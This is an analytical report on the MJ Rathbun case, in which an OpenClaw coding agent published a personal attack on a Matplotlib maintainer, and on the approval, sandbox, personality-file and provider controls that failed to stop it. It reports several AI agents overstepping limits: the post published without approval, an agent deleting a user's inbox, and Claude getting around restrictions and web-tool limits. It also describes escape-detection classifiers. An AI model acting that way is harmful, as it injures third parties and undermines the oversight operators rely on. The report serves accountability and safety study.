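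EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives GitHub's count of 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began as an agent's draft, about six times the March figure. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%, as Rojas (2026) also reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. These figures imply that the total more than doubled in six months, from roughly 108 million a month to somewhat under 275 million. Many of the agents' drafts presumably came from developers who asked for the code and checked it, so this is not a count of unsupervised agents, but projects can no longer treat a contribution from an agent as unusual.

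### Should agents have traceable owners?

Shambaugh thinks better filters for code would miss the main problem. In his third post, he called for rules on identifying AI, operators' liability and tracing who owns an agent, and said platforms should have to enforce them. He did not set out a detailed scheme.

Shambaugh argued that people mostly behave well in public because others know who they are and can stop trusting them. His example was the false quotations in Ars Technica, where the reporter apologised and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with. An agent, he argued, has no such reason to be careful, since its operator can edit, copy or drop it. In his second post, he added that a person who could once ruin a few lives at a time could now use a hundred agents to harm thousands, without anyone finding out who was behind them.

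Labelling agents would not have been enough in Shambaugh's case. He already knew that Rathbun was an agent when he closed the pull request, but he didn't have the name of a person who could stop it. To help someone in his position, disclosure rules have to identify the agent's owner.

Even then, it is not obvious who should be able to see the name. Public anger at the operator was strong, and Shambaugh declined to publish clues he had found to the operator's location and background because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive. That is a good reason not to make a register of owners public. A platform could instead hold the name privately and release it to a court. This would protect operators from an angry public, but they would have to trust the platform to keep the information safe and resist improper demands for it.

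Shambaugh may also have overstated how untraceable the agent was. GitHub had at least an email address, and the companies that sold the operator access to language models probably had payment details. A court might have been able to use these records to identify the operator. But that possibility was not much use to an unpaid volunteer dealing with a hostile post that afternoon, so he had to ask the operator to come forward.

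He devised a way to check a claim of ownership without learning the person's name. The claimant would send him a unique key in private and then post the same key on one of Rathbun's accounts, which only someone with access should be able to do. This proves only that the claimant controls the account. Because Rathbun is an agent, a stranger could also pass the test by persuading it to post the key in a comment.

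The most serious objection to a register is that enforcing it would mostly burden people who don't run agents. An operator could avoid the register by signing up as an ordinary human user. To prevent this, GitHub would have to verify everyone, and contributors who use a pseudonym, perhaps because of an employer or a government, would have to give it up or leave. If GitHub verified only the accounts that admitted to being agents, it would learn the names of the operators least likely to cause trouble.

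Detecting agents by how they write would avoid universal checks, but the comments under Shambaugh's posts show how hard that is. A commenter named Curtis, who was promoting his own agent software, was accused of being an agent. He replied that the accuser had no proof and was defaming him, but admitted that AI had generated his comment. Another comment came from an OpenClaw agent called Ember, with a note that "my human" had posted it. Anyone writing a rule about agents would have to decide whether it covers either case, and a detector that looked only at the text could not tell these comments from those an agent posted by itself.

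Enforcement is also difficult because people can alter OpenClaw's code, so a requirement built into the program would bind only those willing to leave it in. Shambaugh accepts that AI companies' safeguards do not cover open models on people's own computers, which is why he wants platforms to have duties. Platforms have some power over contributions. Matplotlib's code is on GitHub, so an agent needs an account there to contribute. Platforms have much less power over publishing, because an agent banned from GitHub Pages could put the same post on another host within minutes.

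Some of the alternatives do not require a contributor's real name. A reader of Shambaugh's fourth post suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each submission, to make their operators think twice. Another replied that a determined agent might extort the money from someone. The signs of trust that GitHub plans to use are more practical. A pseudonymous contributor can earn access through accepted work, and the owner of an established account has something to lose. But an agent can build up a record of small, useful fixes as well as a person can, so these signs reward patience more than honesty. An operator who abandoned a discredited account could open another, but it would have no record and would face the strictest limits again.

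## What human approval and supervision there was

People can control an agent by limiting in advance what it may do, approving each action before it happens, checking afterwards what it did, and stopping it. An operator may keep one of these controls and neglect the others. Rathbun's operator could have switched the agent off at any time but, by their own account, did not read the attack on Shambaugh before the agent published it.

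OpenClaw offered some form of all four in February 2026. The middle column below is based largely on the operator's anonymous statement, which nobody has verified.

| Control | Available in OpenClaw? | Used for Rathbun? | Could it have stopped the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | Yes, through written instructions, tool settings and the choice of accounts | Yes, but the permission was very broad | Yes, if the agent had been unable to publish by itself |
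| Approval of each action | Yes, for shell commands, but off by default | Apparently not | Yes, if the operator had read the text and refused |
| Monitoring afterwards | Yes, through session records and messages | Loosely, through the blog and short exchanges | No, but it could have shortened the post's time online |
| Power to stop the agent | Yes, by stopping the gateway | Not until about 18 or 19 February | Only if the operator had stepped in before publication |

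### Approval steps for commands

Rathbun published through shell commands, so OpenClaw's approval step for commands was the control that applied most directly to the attack. According to OpenClaw's *Exec Tool* (2026), as it stood on 1 February, the operator had two settings. One determined whether OpenClaw could run no commands, only programs on a permitted list, or all commands. The other determined whether it asked a person for approval never, only for programs missing from the list, or every time. If a command needed approval, OpenClaw held it, notified the model that approval was pending, and reported back once the person had answered or the time had run out.

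Software enforces this rule. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that the check happens on the machine that runs the command, and that OpenClaw refuses the command by default if it cannot show the request to anyone. The machine can therefore block a command even if the model misreads an instruction or gives it too little weight.

By default, an OpenClaw agent could run any command at any hour without human approval, although the settings suggested otherwise. The default location for running commands was called "sandbox", and the approval setting was to ask about unlisted programs. But sandboxing itself was off, so OpenClaw ran commands directly on the machine without prompting the operator. To get prompts, the operator had to explicitly send commands to the gateway's machine and configure approvals there, or else turn sandboxing on.

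The operator's published remarks do not mention approvals. GitHub's records provide some independent evidence. They show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and one person could hardly have approved every command over that time.

The operator may have used a list of permitted programs, but it would not have helped, because OpenClaw matched commands to the list by the program's location on the disk, regardless of what the program would do. An operator who listed gh and git so that the agent could read reviews and push code would also have permitted it to comment on a pull request and push a blog post. Only the strictest setting would have caught the attack, and it would also have interrupted the agent every time it looked up a comment.

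### Sandboxes and the virtual machine

OpenClaw's sandbox is a Docker container. The agent's tools run inside it while the gateway stays outside. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) acknowledges that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but says that it limits access to files and processes when the model "does something dumb".

Containers had no network connection by default and did not inherit the credentials in the host's environment settings. With those defaults, gh could not have reached GitHub from inside the container, so both the attack and all of the agent's scientific code would have stayed on the machine.

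An agent that contributes to public projects needs network access and a token. *Docker Sandbox*, a guide to one user-built setup for OpenClaw, describes how commands run once an operator has provided both. Ordinary file reads run in a container without network access. Commands that start with `gh` run successfully in a second container, which has internet access and the GitHub token. A comment linking to a personal attack would go through this second container, just as a pull request would.

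Shambaugh reports that Rathbun's operator described a different arrangement, a "sandboxed virtual machine". A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software. If the gateway ran inside it, as the description implies, the virtual machine was OpenClaw's host. The description would therefore be true even if the operator had left OpenClaw's own sandbox and approvals off.

Like the separate accounts, the virtual machine protected the operator but not Shambaugh. It kept the agent away from the operator's documents and passwords, but the agent needed internet access to do its job, and Shambaugh's history of contributions was already on the public web. If the description is accurate, the operator had considered only the damage an unsupervised agent might do to their own things.

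### Permission in advance and the rule to ask first

OpenClaw also came with a default plain-language rule about public actions, in the template for AGENTS.md, the file of operating instructions. The agent could freely read files, search the web and work within its workspace, but it was supposed to ask before "sending emails, tweets, public posts", before doing anything that left the machine, and whenever it was uncertain. The rule was in the template before February and still there in the middle of the year, so a new agent in February very probably had it. A mid-2026 copy of OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, the personality file, has a similar line: "When in doubt, ask before acting externally."

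Unlike the approval step, these rules are only text in the model's input, and OpenClaw does not check a command against them before running it. Notes from Zero's *How OpenClaw Works* describes the contents of AGENTS.md as "Social rules, not technical ones", but it is too confident in saying that if a file tells the agent to ask, it asks. On 23 February, Willison (2026) quoted a user who had told their OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete their inbox. This anecdote shows that models can ignore such an instruction, though not how often they do.

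The SOUL.md that Rathbun's operator published lacks the default line about asking before external actions. Shambaugh's account does not reproduce the agent's AGENTS.md, so it is unclear whether that file kept the rule about public posts. If it did, the rule would have conflicted with the operator's order to blog about the agent's work. A model given both instructions could reasonably have treated the order to blog as the permission it was supposed to ask for.

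The operator seems to have relied only on the agent's personality file to keep it safe. Nenad N, a software developer who commented on Shambaugh's fourth post, argued that this file contained the agent's entire safety layer. That slightly overstates the case, since commercial models are also trained against harassment, and OpenClaw had an approval step that the operator could have turned on.

### The operator's daily routine

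The only account of how the operator supervised Rathbun is their own. In the statement that Shambaugh published, they described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". They typically sent messages such as "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?" When the agent reported a comment or mention on GitHub, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

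The agent had been bringing comments to a person before answering them, which is a crude form of approval, and in that last reply the operator told it to stop. Because OpenClaw keeps notes between sessions, the reply could also have become standing permission to answer without checking first.

The operator says the agent also sent messages about the negative feedback it received after commenting on the Matplotlib pull request with a link to its attack. They say they replied only, "you should act more professional". If so, monitoring worked to some extent, because the operator learned that something had gone wrong and could have removed the post. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept running for six more days. By Shambaugh's timeline, 51 of the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity came after publication. The operator's remark may have prompted the agent's apology, but no public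 record connects them.

Shambaugh gives good reasons to doubt parts of this account. The operator had an incentive to understate their involvement, the statement could be invented, and no activity logs are available beyond GitHub's. However, a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes partly supports the account. Before the operator came forward, the agent wrote in that comment that it had received guidance only after the Matplotlib incident.

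But the agent said that guidance was to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing", which is more specific than a remark about professionalism. Either the operator gave more direction than they later reported, or the model embellished the guidance. Embellishment is quite possible, since the agent claimed in the same comment to have deployed itself.

### The case for light supervision

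The operator's approach was careless, but there is a serious argument for leaving an agent mostly alone. OpenClaw is useful because it works while its owner is asleep or busy. An owner who has to approve every command might as well do the work. People who face constant approval prompts also tend to stop reading them. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, argued that making OpenClaw safe turns it back into ChatGPT with extra steps: "It's only useful when it's dangerous." She meant this as a reason not to use OpenClaw, but an enthusiast could accept the premise and use it anyway.

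The usual proposal is to require human approval only for actions that are public or hard to reverse. The agent's log of the attack contains four public acts: pushing to the website, posting a comment, deleting it and replacing it. Under a rule limited to public acts, the agent would have needed the operator's approval four times, but could have researched and drafted without it.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, takes this approach in the rules it suggests for agents. An agent may write to a branch or a drafts folder, but it must not post, merge or push to a release channel. If a task requires sending something, the agent writes the text and says that a person must send it. Changing a status label does not count as publishing. These rules are also only text for a model to read, and the foundation advises projects to delete any they will not enforce.

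Such a rule is harder to enforce in software than to state, because the same command pushes both unfinished code and blog posts. Rathbun's operator could have avoided the problem by putting the website under an account that the agent could not use. The agent could then have proposed each post as a pull request, and nothing would have gone online until the operator accepted it. This would have added little work, since the operator says they meant to read the blog anyway. GitHub comments would have needed a separate control.

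An approval step also depends on the operator reading the draft. Curtis, the commenter promoting his own agent software, claimed that his system would have held the attack as a draft until the operator approved it. An operator who habitually replied "you respond, dont ask me" might have approved it unread. The operator would then have found it harder to deny responsibility, but the same post about Shambaugh would still have been published.

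### Model providers and the missing off switch

Language model providers can sometimes notice what an operator misses. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, warns that OpenClaw poses a privacy risk because it may send users' messages, files and emails to the provider without the users realising. A provider could use the same information to spot an agent gathering material about a person, and then refuse to continue or close the customer's account.

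The operator described switching between providers, which would have made such an agent harder to spot because each company received only the calls to its own models. One provider might have seen the agent reading a maintainer's profile, which is normal before contributing to a project, while another saw it drafting a blog post. The Decoder says the switching was meant to make the agent harder to spot, though Shambaugh's wording could also describe a side effect.

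Switching between models may not have hidden the attack itself from a provider. The operator has not said which model was running, but if the agent used only one during the attack, that model's provider received the closed pull request, the research and the finished text. Switching would have hidden more over the following days, when a provider would have needed to connect many separate requests to see a pattern.

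No company could have shut Rathbun down centrally, because OpenClaw, as catalaize describes it, runs on the user's own machine without a vendor-hosted service. Its MIT licence also lets anyone change the code, so operators could refuse or undo an update that disabled certain behaviour.

Other companies could each have cut off part of the agent. GitHub could have suspended its account, which would have ended its contributions there and probably taken down its website, but the program would have kept running. A model provider could have closed the operator's account, but the operator could then have switched to another provider. The newsletter *OpenClaw is an AI beast* counts being able to switch as an advantage if a provider "starts mistreating you", but it also helps operators who have been cut off for misuse.

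That left the operator, who could stop the gateway or shut down the entire virtual machine. Operators may have trouble stopping an agent quickly. The user Willison quotes could not use their phone to stop an agent from deleting their email and had to run to the computer. Nothing suggests that Rathbun's operator had this problem.

### Anthropic's controls in October 2026

A company that runs its own agents has much more control over them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude acting on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government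 websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

Like Rathbun's post, the tip reached people outside the system before anyone had checked it. But Anthropic had records to review, and it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also restricted internet access for its internal evaluations and strengthened its monitoring. No organisation held equivalent records for Rathbun or could have restricted internet access for OpenClaw agents in general.

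Even complete records are useful only if someone searches them properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers more serious break-ins during tests, reports that the company's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million and found no other cases as severe.

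Anthropic has also automated some intervention. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This means nobody has to approve every step, but the classifier can catch only the kinds of action it recognises.

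### OpenClaw's controls in late 2026

OpenClaw's developers loosened one default within months of the incident. By spring 2026, commands sent to the gateway's machine ran with full permission and without prompts, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, which calls this "YOLO" mode. The change made little difference to installations left on their default settings, which had already run commands without approval in February. But in February, an operator who explicitly chose to run commands on the gateway's machine got a list of permitted commands and a prompt for anything not on it. By spring, that operator had to tighten both OpenClaw's configuration and a separate approvals file to get the same protection.

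In version 2026.6.9's "auto" mode, OpenClaw runs listed commands at once and sends others to an automatic reviewer before turning to a person, according to its *Exec approvals*. This reduces the number of prompts, but it might not have stopped Rathbun. If gh and git were on the list, their commands would never have reached the reviewer. Even if the reviewer had seen the push, it would have needed to open the post, because a push command does not contain the text it publishes.

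Later documentation describes firmer limits on the model. According to OpenClaw, when prompts are on, a model can request a stricter approval setting for a command but not a looser one, and a session that requires a sandbox stays in it. By October, the documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) also listed pages on trust boundaries, policy as code, and identity and roles.

The written rule about public actions has changed too. Under the late November version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, an agent may do anything the user asked for, including posting on their behalf, and should ask first only about public actions the user did not request. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* has a similar instruction to check before public actions "nobody asked for". This wording resolves the old conflict between an order to blog and a rule against posting without permission in favour of posting. A model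 with Rathbun's orders could have counted the attack as requested. The November template also lets an agent "commit and push your own changes" without asking, which is how Rathbun put the attack online.

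## The agent's written instructions and who wrote them

Rathbun's operator gave the agent a few short instructions, mostly about code. Its manner came from SOUL.md, a file of about 300 words that OpenClaw sent to the model with the other workspace files. The operator published this file when they came forward, and Shambaugh and many of his readers looked to it to explain the attack.

A personality file affects what a model writes without changing the numbers the model learned in training. A language model continues the text it is given, so if that text begins by describing a proud, blunt programmer, the model is more likely to write what such a person would write. If the operator deletes the description, it stops affecting the model from the next call, except through notes the agent saved while the description was in place.

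According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw skips blank workspace files and by default truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters. Rathbun's SOUL.md was roughly a tenth of that length, so the model should have received all of it.

The agent may also edit the file. OpenClaw's default version ends with an invitation to update the file as the agent learns who it is, and the agent can do this with an ordinary file tool. Later runs then receive the new text as an instruction. Another default line instructs the agent to tell the user about any change. An operator who does not want the agent to edit the file can make it read-only.

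### The agent's task

In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent's main job was to act as "an autonomous scientific coder", finding bugs in science-related open-source projects, fixing them and opening pull requests. The Matplotlib change was a speed-up, not a bug fix, so the agent was already interpreting the job loosely, as a human contributor might.

The operator's published instructions call for pull requests but do not cover what to do when a project refuses one, how to treat the volunteers who decide, or when to drop a matter. The other instructions all encourage more activity: respond to issues, blog often, "respond how you want".

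It is unclear where the agent kept these orders. The operator may have put them in AGENTS.md or typed them into the chat, in which case they remained in the conversation and the agent's notes.

### What the personality file contained

The opening lines of Rathbun's SOUL.md describe the agent as "important" and a "scientific programming God". A later line adds that it should be "good and perfect" and not a "slop programmer" (slop is slang for careless AI output).

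Several lines in the file encourage confrontation. They instruct the agent to have strong opinions, stop hedging and "commit to a take". "Don't stand down" instructs it not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it and to push back when necessary. "Call things out" instructs it to speak up about dumb ideas without sugarcoating. "Don't stand down" applies only if the agent is right, but the file gives it no way to check, and the instruction to stop hedging discourages it from questioning whether it is right.

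The lines on speech are mostly about style. The agent should skip pleasantries, use one sentence where one is enough, be funny and swear "when it lands". But one line tells it to champion free speech and support the First Amendment to the US Constitution. That amendment restricts governments, so it does not oblige a volunteer project to accept anyone's code, but a model could still take the line as encouragement to publish.

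On independence, the agent should work things out for itself, read the documentation and ask only if it gets stuck.

A short section on restraint, called "The Only Real Rule", consists of "Don't be an asshole", a ban on leaking private information, and "Everything else is fair game". The line about calling things out also includes "Charm over cruelty".

### Comparison with OpenClaw's default

The default wording barely changed in the first months of 2026. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, print the default they used in April. It agrees closely with the unchanged parts of two users' files, a *SOUL.md* stored on 29 January and a *SOUL.md* (2026) from late March. A new agent in early February would have started with this text:

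| OpenClaw's default | Rathbun's file | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone" | "You're important", and a programming God | Altered |
| Help without filler phrases | "Just answer", with an expletive | Altered |
| "Have opinions"; the agent is allowed to disagree | "Have strong opinions"; the agent must commit to one | Altered |
| Try to find the answer before asking | The same advice, in stronger language | Altered |
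| Concise or thorough, as needed | "Brevity is mandatory" | Altered |
| "Private things stay private" | "Don't leak private shit" | Altered |
| Be careful with emails, tweets and anything public | None | Dropped |
| Ask before acting externally when in doubt | None | Dropped |
| No half-baked replies on messaging services | None | Dropped |
| "You're not the user's voice" | None | Dropped |
| "Remember you're a guest" | None | Dropped |
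| None | "Don't stand down", "Call things out", swearing, humour, free speech | Added |
| None | "Don't be an asshole", "Everything else is fair game" | Added |
| The files are the agent's memory; it may edit this one and should tell the user | The same | Kept |

The agent's instructions retained none of the default's cautions about acting in public. They retained the privacy rule, but it didn't prevent the attack because the attack drew on Shambaugh's public record.

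The new rule, "Everything else is fair game", also changed what the agent should do when in doubt about a public action. Instead of asking, as it should under the default, it may go ahead unless the action is nasty or leaks a secret, and the model judges for itself what is nasty. The operator's order to blog might have outweighed the default's cautions anyway, but without them the model had one less reason to hesitate.

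The lines that remained also became more forceful. Under OpenClaw's default, the agent may disagree and find things boring, while under Rathbun's file it must take a side. The default already has some of this style, including criticism of "corporate" assistants, so whoever edited Rathbun's file was exaggerating it. The default and Rathbun's file both include the words "You're not a chatbot", which some online critics of Rathbun's file treated as a sinister instruction to impersonate a person.

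### "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out"

The agent also provided a copy of SOUL.md, separate from the operator's. After the operator's statement, the agent disclosed more of its configuration in a post on Rathbun's website titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". Shambaugh warns that this disclosure may be incomplete or inaccurate. Neither his account of the post nor the operator's remarks he reprints name the language models the agent used.

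The SOUL.md in the agent's post matched the operator's copy except that it lacked the last several lines. Shambaugh does not list the missing lines, but the operator's copy ends with the passage about memory, the request to tell the user about changes, and the invitation to edit the file. If those lines were absent from the working file, the agent had less encouragement to rewrite its own instructions. A simpler explanation is that the model cut the text short when copying it, since the lines are standard OpenClaw text that a new file would have included.

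The match between the two copies is weak evidence that either is authentic. The operator controlled both the machine and the website, so they could have supplied both copies. Both also date from after the attack, so any edit made between 11 February and the operator's disclosure would appear in both. A commenter named Joe wondered whether the file had changed after the agent had been exposed to the internet for a while.

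The agent commented on who wrote the file: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Without a note about who had written the file, the model could only guess, so its comment is not reliable evidence of who wrote it.

### Who wrote which lines?

The spelling mistakes in the file, "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment", are good evidence that a person wrote at least some of it. Language models seldom make such mistakes unless they are copying or imitating someone. Shambaugh also singled out both lines as having a distinctly human voice.

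Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes, as a word processor does, while the agent's posts used plain ones. In the SOUL.md he reproduces, only the "Don't stand down" line has curly apostrophes. That line therefore probably came from a different source than the lines around it, and quite possibly the operator typed it. This is not conclusive, because the agent could have copied text from a web page, or the operator could have retyped the line while preparing the statement.

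Other lines read more like a model's work, as Shambaugh also found. In one, a well-placed expletive "hits different than sterile corporate praise". The pronouns are also inconsistent in two places. "You" means the agent almost throughout the file, but under "Call things out" the agent is the speaker in "I'll say so". The brevity rule ends with "one sentence is what you get!", where "you" can only be the operator. Both lines would make sense if the operator had asked for blunt, short answers and a model had mixed up the pronouns when turning the request into a file entry.

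Such requests were easy to find, at least later. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a ready-made prompt for having an agent rewrite its own file. It also recommends five rules: take a position, leave out padding, joke when it fits, object to bad ideas immediately, and keep replies short unless detail would help. Rathbun's file has a counterpart to each. The guide may be newer than the attack, and many people want these qualities in a chatbot. But OpenClaw's developers are unlikely to have based their advice on a notorious agent, so a common earlier source is more plausible. If similar advice was circulating in early February, the operator could have produced much of the file's bluntness by pasting in a single request. The model would then have written the words, but on the operator's orders and all at once rather than through gradual drift.

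Those five rules do not account for "Don't stand down" or "Champion Free Speech", the two lines whose origin the operator claimed not to know. The operator wrote that they could not tell which "specific model iteration" had introduced or changed some of the lines, and assumed that contact with Moltbook had caused "configuration drift". But one of the two lines contains a misspelling that looks human, and the other uses the operator's style of apostrophe. On the available evidence, these are among the lines most likely to have come from a person. The operator may still be telling the truth, since a model could have reworked something they had typed and forgotten.

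The file also had little time to drift from the default. bb88, in *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, quotes the opening of the operator's statement, which covers "the last two weeks or so". Counting back from about 17 February puts the agent's start around the 3rd, eight days before the attack. At the default interval, the heartbeat would have fired almost 400 times in those eight days, so the agent could have rewritten the file. But the file differs from the default in nearly every line outside the final section, which is a lot for an agent to change unprompted in a week.

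Two other users' files changed less than Rathbun's, which lost most of its original restraints. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes an agent that left most of its SOUL.md alone and added a short section about things it had learned. When asked why it had not changed more, the agent replied that it did not have enough experience "to rewrite the foundational stuff yet". The user's file stored on 29 January similarly keeps the default cautions and adds a dated section of rules about responding to messages. Two files are too few to show what is typical.

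The operator and the agent could also have written the file together on the first day. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw creates a file called BOOTSTRAP.md only in new workspaces, for a setup ritual. The default AGENTS.md contains instructions for the agent to follow BOOTSTRAP.md, "figure out who you are", and then delete the file. An operator who typed a few excited lines at that stage and let the model fill in the rest would have got a file much like Rathbun's.

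Shambaugh similarly thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent made some edits and additions. Later research has sometimes presented the agent's self-editing as more certain than he did. Wilson and colleagues cite his posts for "documented cases of personality drift", but he presented self-editing as one possibility and the operator deliberately writing a combative file as another.

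No version history of SOUL.md is public. OpenClaw saves a record of each session, so if the agent changed the file, the record should contain the tool call, its date and the new text. It would also contain the operator's messages, including any request for a rewrite. The operator has not published these records or explained why they could not show who wrote the two lines. Either way, the operator could have read the whole file in about a minute at any time before the attack.

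### Did the file cause the attack?

The published file contains no order to attack anyone and no jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model past its safety training. Shambaugh contrasts it with a real jailbreak full of fake system commands and strange formatting, and The Decoder also notes how ordinary the file looks. The blogger Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes, suspected that the lines about being a god and championing free speech "may have set it off", but called the configuration "very tame".

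*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collects real-world incidents from public reports, lists the Matplotlib case and attributes it to "strategic misalignment, rather than malicious prompting". Malicious prompting can be ruled out only if the operator published the real file and described their messages honestly. "Strategic" is also a strong word, because it implies that the agent attacked Shambaugh to get its code accepted. The post could equally have been an imitation of an angry contributor, with no plan behind it.

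The attack closely resembles the file's instructions. Shambaugh had closed the pull request because of who submitted it, which a model told to resist being bullied could easily classify as bullying. The post's charge of hypocrisy is a way of calling things out, and the post states its case without hedging. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how these instructions would lead an agent to write such a rant.

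But Rathbun also broke several of the file's rules. The attack was cruel and had little charm. It was also long, at about 1,100 words, though the brevity rule concerns answers and may not apply to blog posts. The file told the agent to read the documentation first, yet in its apology the agent promised to do better at reading project policies. Most readers would also say that publishing a personal attack on a volunteer broke the rule "Don't be an asshole". The model may not have classed it that way, because writers who believe they are exposing prejudice rarely think they are misbehaving. The rule is too vague to settle the matter, whereas an instruction never to criticise a maintainer by name would have ruled out the post.

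The file also cannot explain why the agent attacked when it did. OpenClaw would have supplied SOUL.md throughout the agent's work on other projects, and Shambaugh knew of no other attack by the agent. Something about the Matplotlib refusal must also have mattered, perhaps that it was about the agent's identity and left nothing in the code to fix.

A model might have written a similar post without this file. One of Shambaugh's commenters, Jeff, described these models as mimicry programs that respond the way people on the internet do, and rejected open-source contributors have long written angry posts. Another commenter, Évelyne, thought the post was too far removed from the file's instructions, and suspected that a person was steering the agent as a role-playing character. The file probably made an attack more likely, but we can't tell from its text by how much.

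### Experiments with personality files

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University ran the closest available test. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and woke each about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. One agent kept the default files. Four others differed from it only in SOUL.md, four only in their language model and four only in AGENTS.md. The researchers calculated a contradiction score for the agents' posts by dividing the number of phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" by the number of sentences.

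| Agent | Average words per post or comment | Question marks per sentence | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default files | 92 | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Contrarian (SOUL.md changed) | 122 | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Explainer (SOUL.md changed) | 261 | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Mirror (SOUL.md changed) | 84 | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| Oracle (SOUL.md changed) | 9 | 0% | 3.2% |
| Four agents with other models | 96 to 216 | 0% to 2.6% | 13.6% to 20.2% |
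| Four agents with other AGENTS.md files | 66 to 93 | 5.0% to 18.6% | 4.8% to 7.0% |

Contrarian, the agent most like Rathbun, had a file with praise for disagreement and an instruction to be unbothered by pushback. It contradicted others three times as often as the default agent. Changing the model also raised the rate of contradiction, but by less, nearly doubling it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rathbun's operator switched between models, so the same SOUL.md may have produced a more argumentative agent on some days than on others.

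The study probably overstates what a personality file does by itself. At every session, the researchers reminded the default agent and the four with altered personalities to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", but they did not remind the agents with other models. Each condition had only one agent, so chance could explain some of the differences. Some of the results show little more than that the agents followed instructions. For example, Oracle was told to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph, and it averaged nine words.

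The study measured style, not harm. An agent can score highly for contradiction by writing polite sentences that contain "but". Contrarian's file included the rule "Never personally attack", and the published figures do not show whether the agent followed it.

The four agents with altered AGENTS.md files offer a rough test of whether written cautions help. Two had full autonomy, and two had instructions to be conservative and avoid provocative exchanges. The two pairs had almost identical average contradiction scores, at about 6%. However, these scores would not reflect posts that a cautious agent decided not to publish, and keeping a post from being published was the effect that mattered most in Shambaugh's case.

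*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five agents that had been living on a virtual island, this time without their personality file, SOUL.md, and with much shorter standing instructions. After 30 hours, there was no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. This does not contradict the Moltbook study, because an agent may choose the same activities and still talk very differently while doing them. For Rathbun, it suggests that SOUL.md had little to do with the agent's habit of looking for code to fix, though it may have strongly influenced the tone of its replies.

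*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on decisions. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini first had a self-description that stressed careful reasoning about uncertainty, then one that stressed short, decisive answers with few caveats. The model advised on five awkward situations, including a suspicious payment and a security fix with incomplete data, and a second model scored its answers. With the decisive description, the score for favouring immediate action rose from 3.0 to 6.0, and the score for acknowledging uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 4.0. Rathbun's file contains similar orders to stop hedging and commit to a take. An agent that acknowledges less uncertainty is less likely to check whether a comparison of two speed-ups is fair before basing an accusation on it.

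Tallam then tested whether the change was reversible. After the agent had worked under the decisive description and saved memories, Tallam restored the careful description but left the memories in place. The score for decisive style, which had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained. The agent may partly have been obeying the user, since the training conversations had rewarded speed and confidence and the memories could record those as the user's wishes. The test also covered only one model and five tasks. Still, it suggests that an operator who repairs a bad SOUL.md should check the agent's saved memories as well.

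There is less evidence on how agents edit their own descriptions. *MicroVerse* (2026) simulated 25 agents that competed for water on a grid and could revise their own profiles as they reflected on events. The agents added 111 moral boundaries in the pilot, 27 of them about self-deception. So agents do revise their profiles when a program lets them, and some of what they add limits their own behavior. The figure counts only additions, so it doesn't show how often an agent would delete a rule against acting in public.

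No one appears to have published a test of Rathbun's SOUL.md, though one would be easy to run. An experimenter could show a model the closed pull request and Shambaugh's comment, give it a blog, and compare Rathbun's SOUL.md with the default and with versions that differ by a single line. Counting the personal attacks over enough runs would show how much each line contributed. The experimenter would have to guess which model to use and leave out the agent's memory files, because neither is public. If Tallam's result holds more widely, those files could matter as much as SOUL.md.

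## What Moltbook is and what part it played

MJ Rathbun's operator blamed Moltbook for lines in the agent's personality file that they could not explain. They wrote that they had connected the agent to the site early on, and "I assume that is where some configuration drift occurred". Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched the site in late January 2026, and its homepage described humans as "welcome to observe".

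The site works much like Reddit. Each post belongs to a topic community, called a submolt, and other agents can comment on it or vote it up or down. People read the site in a browser, while agents fetch posts, comment and vote through a programming interface, which is a set of fixed requests.

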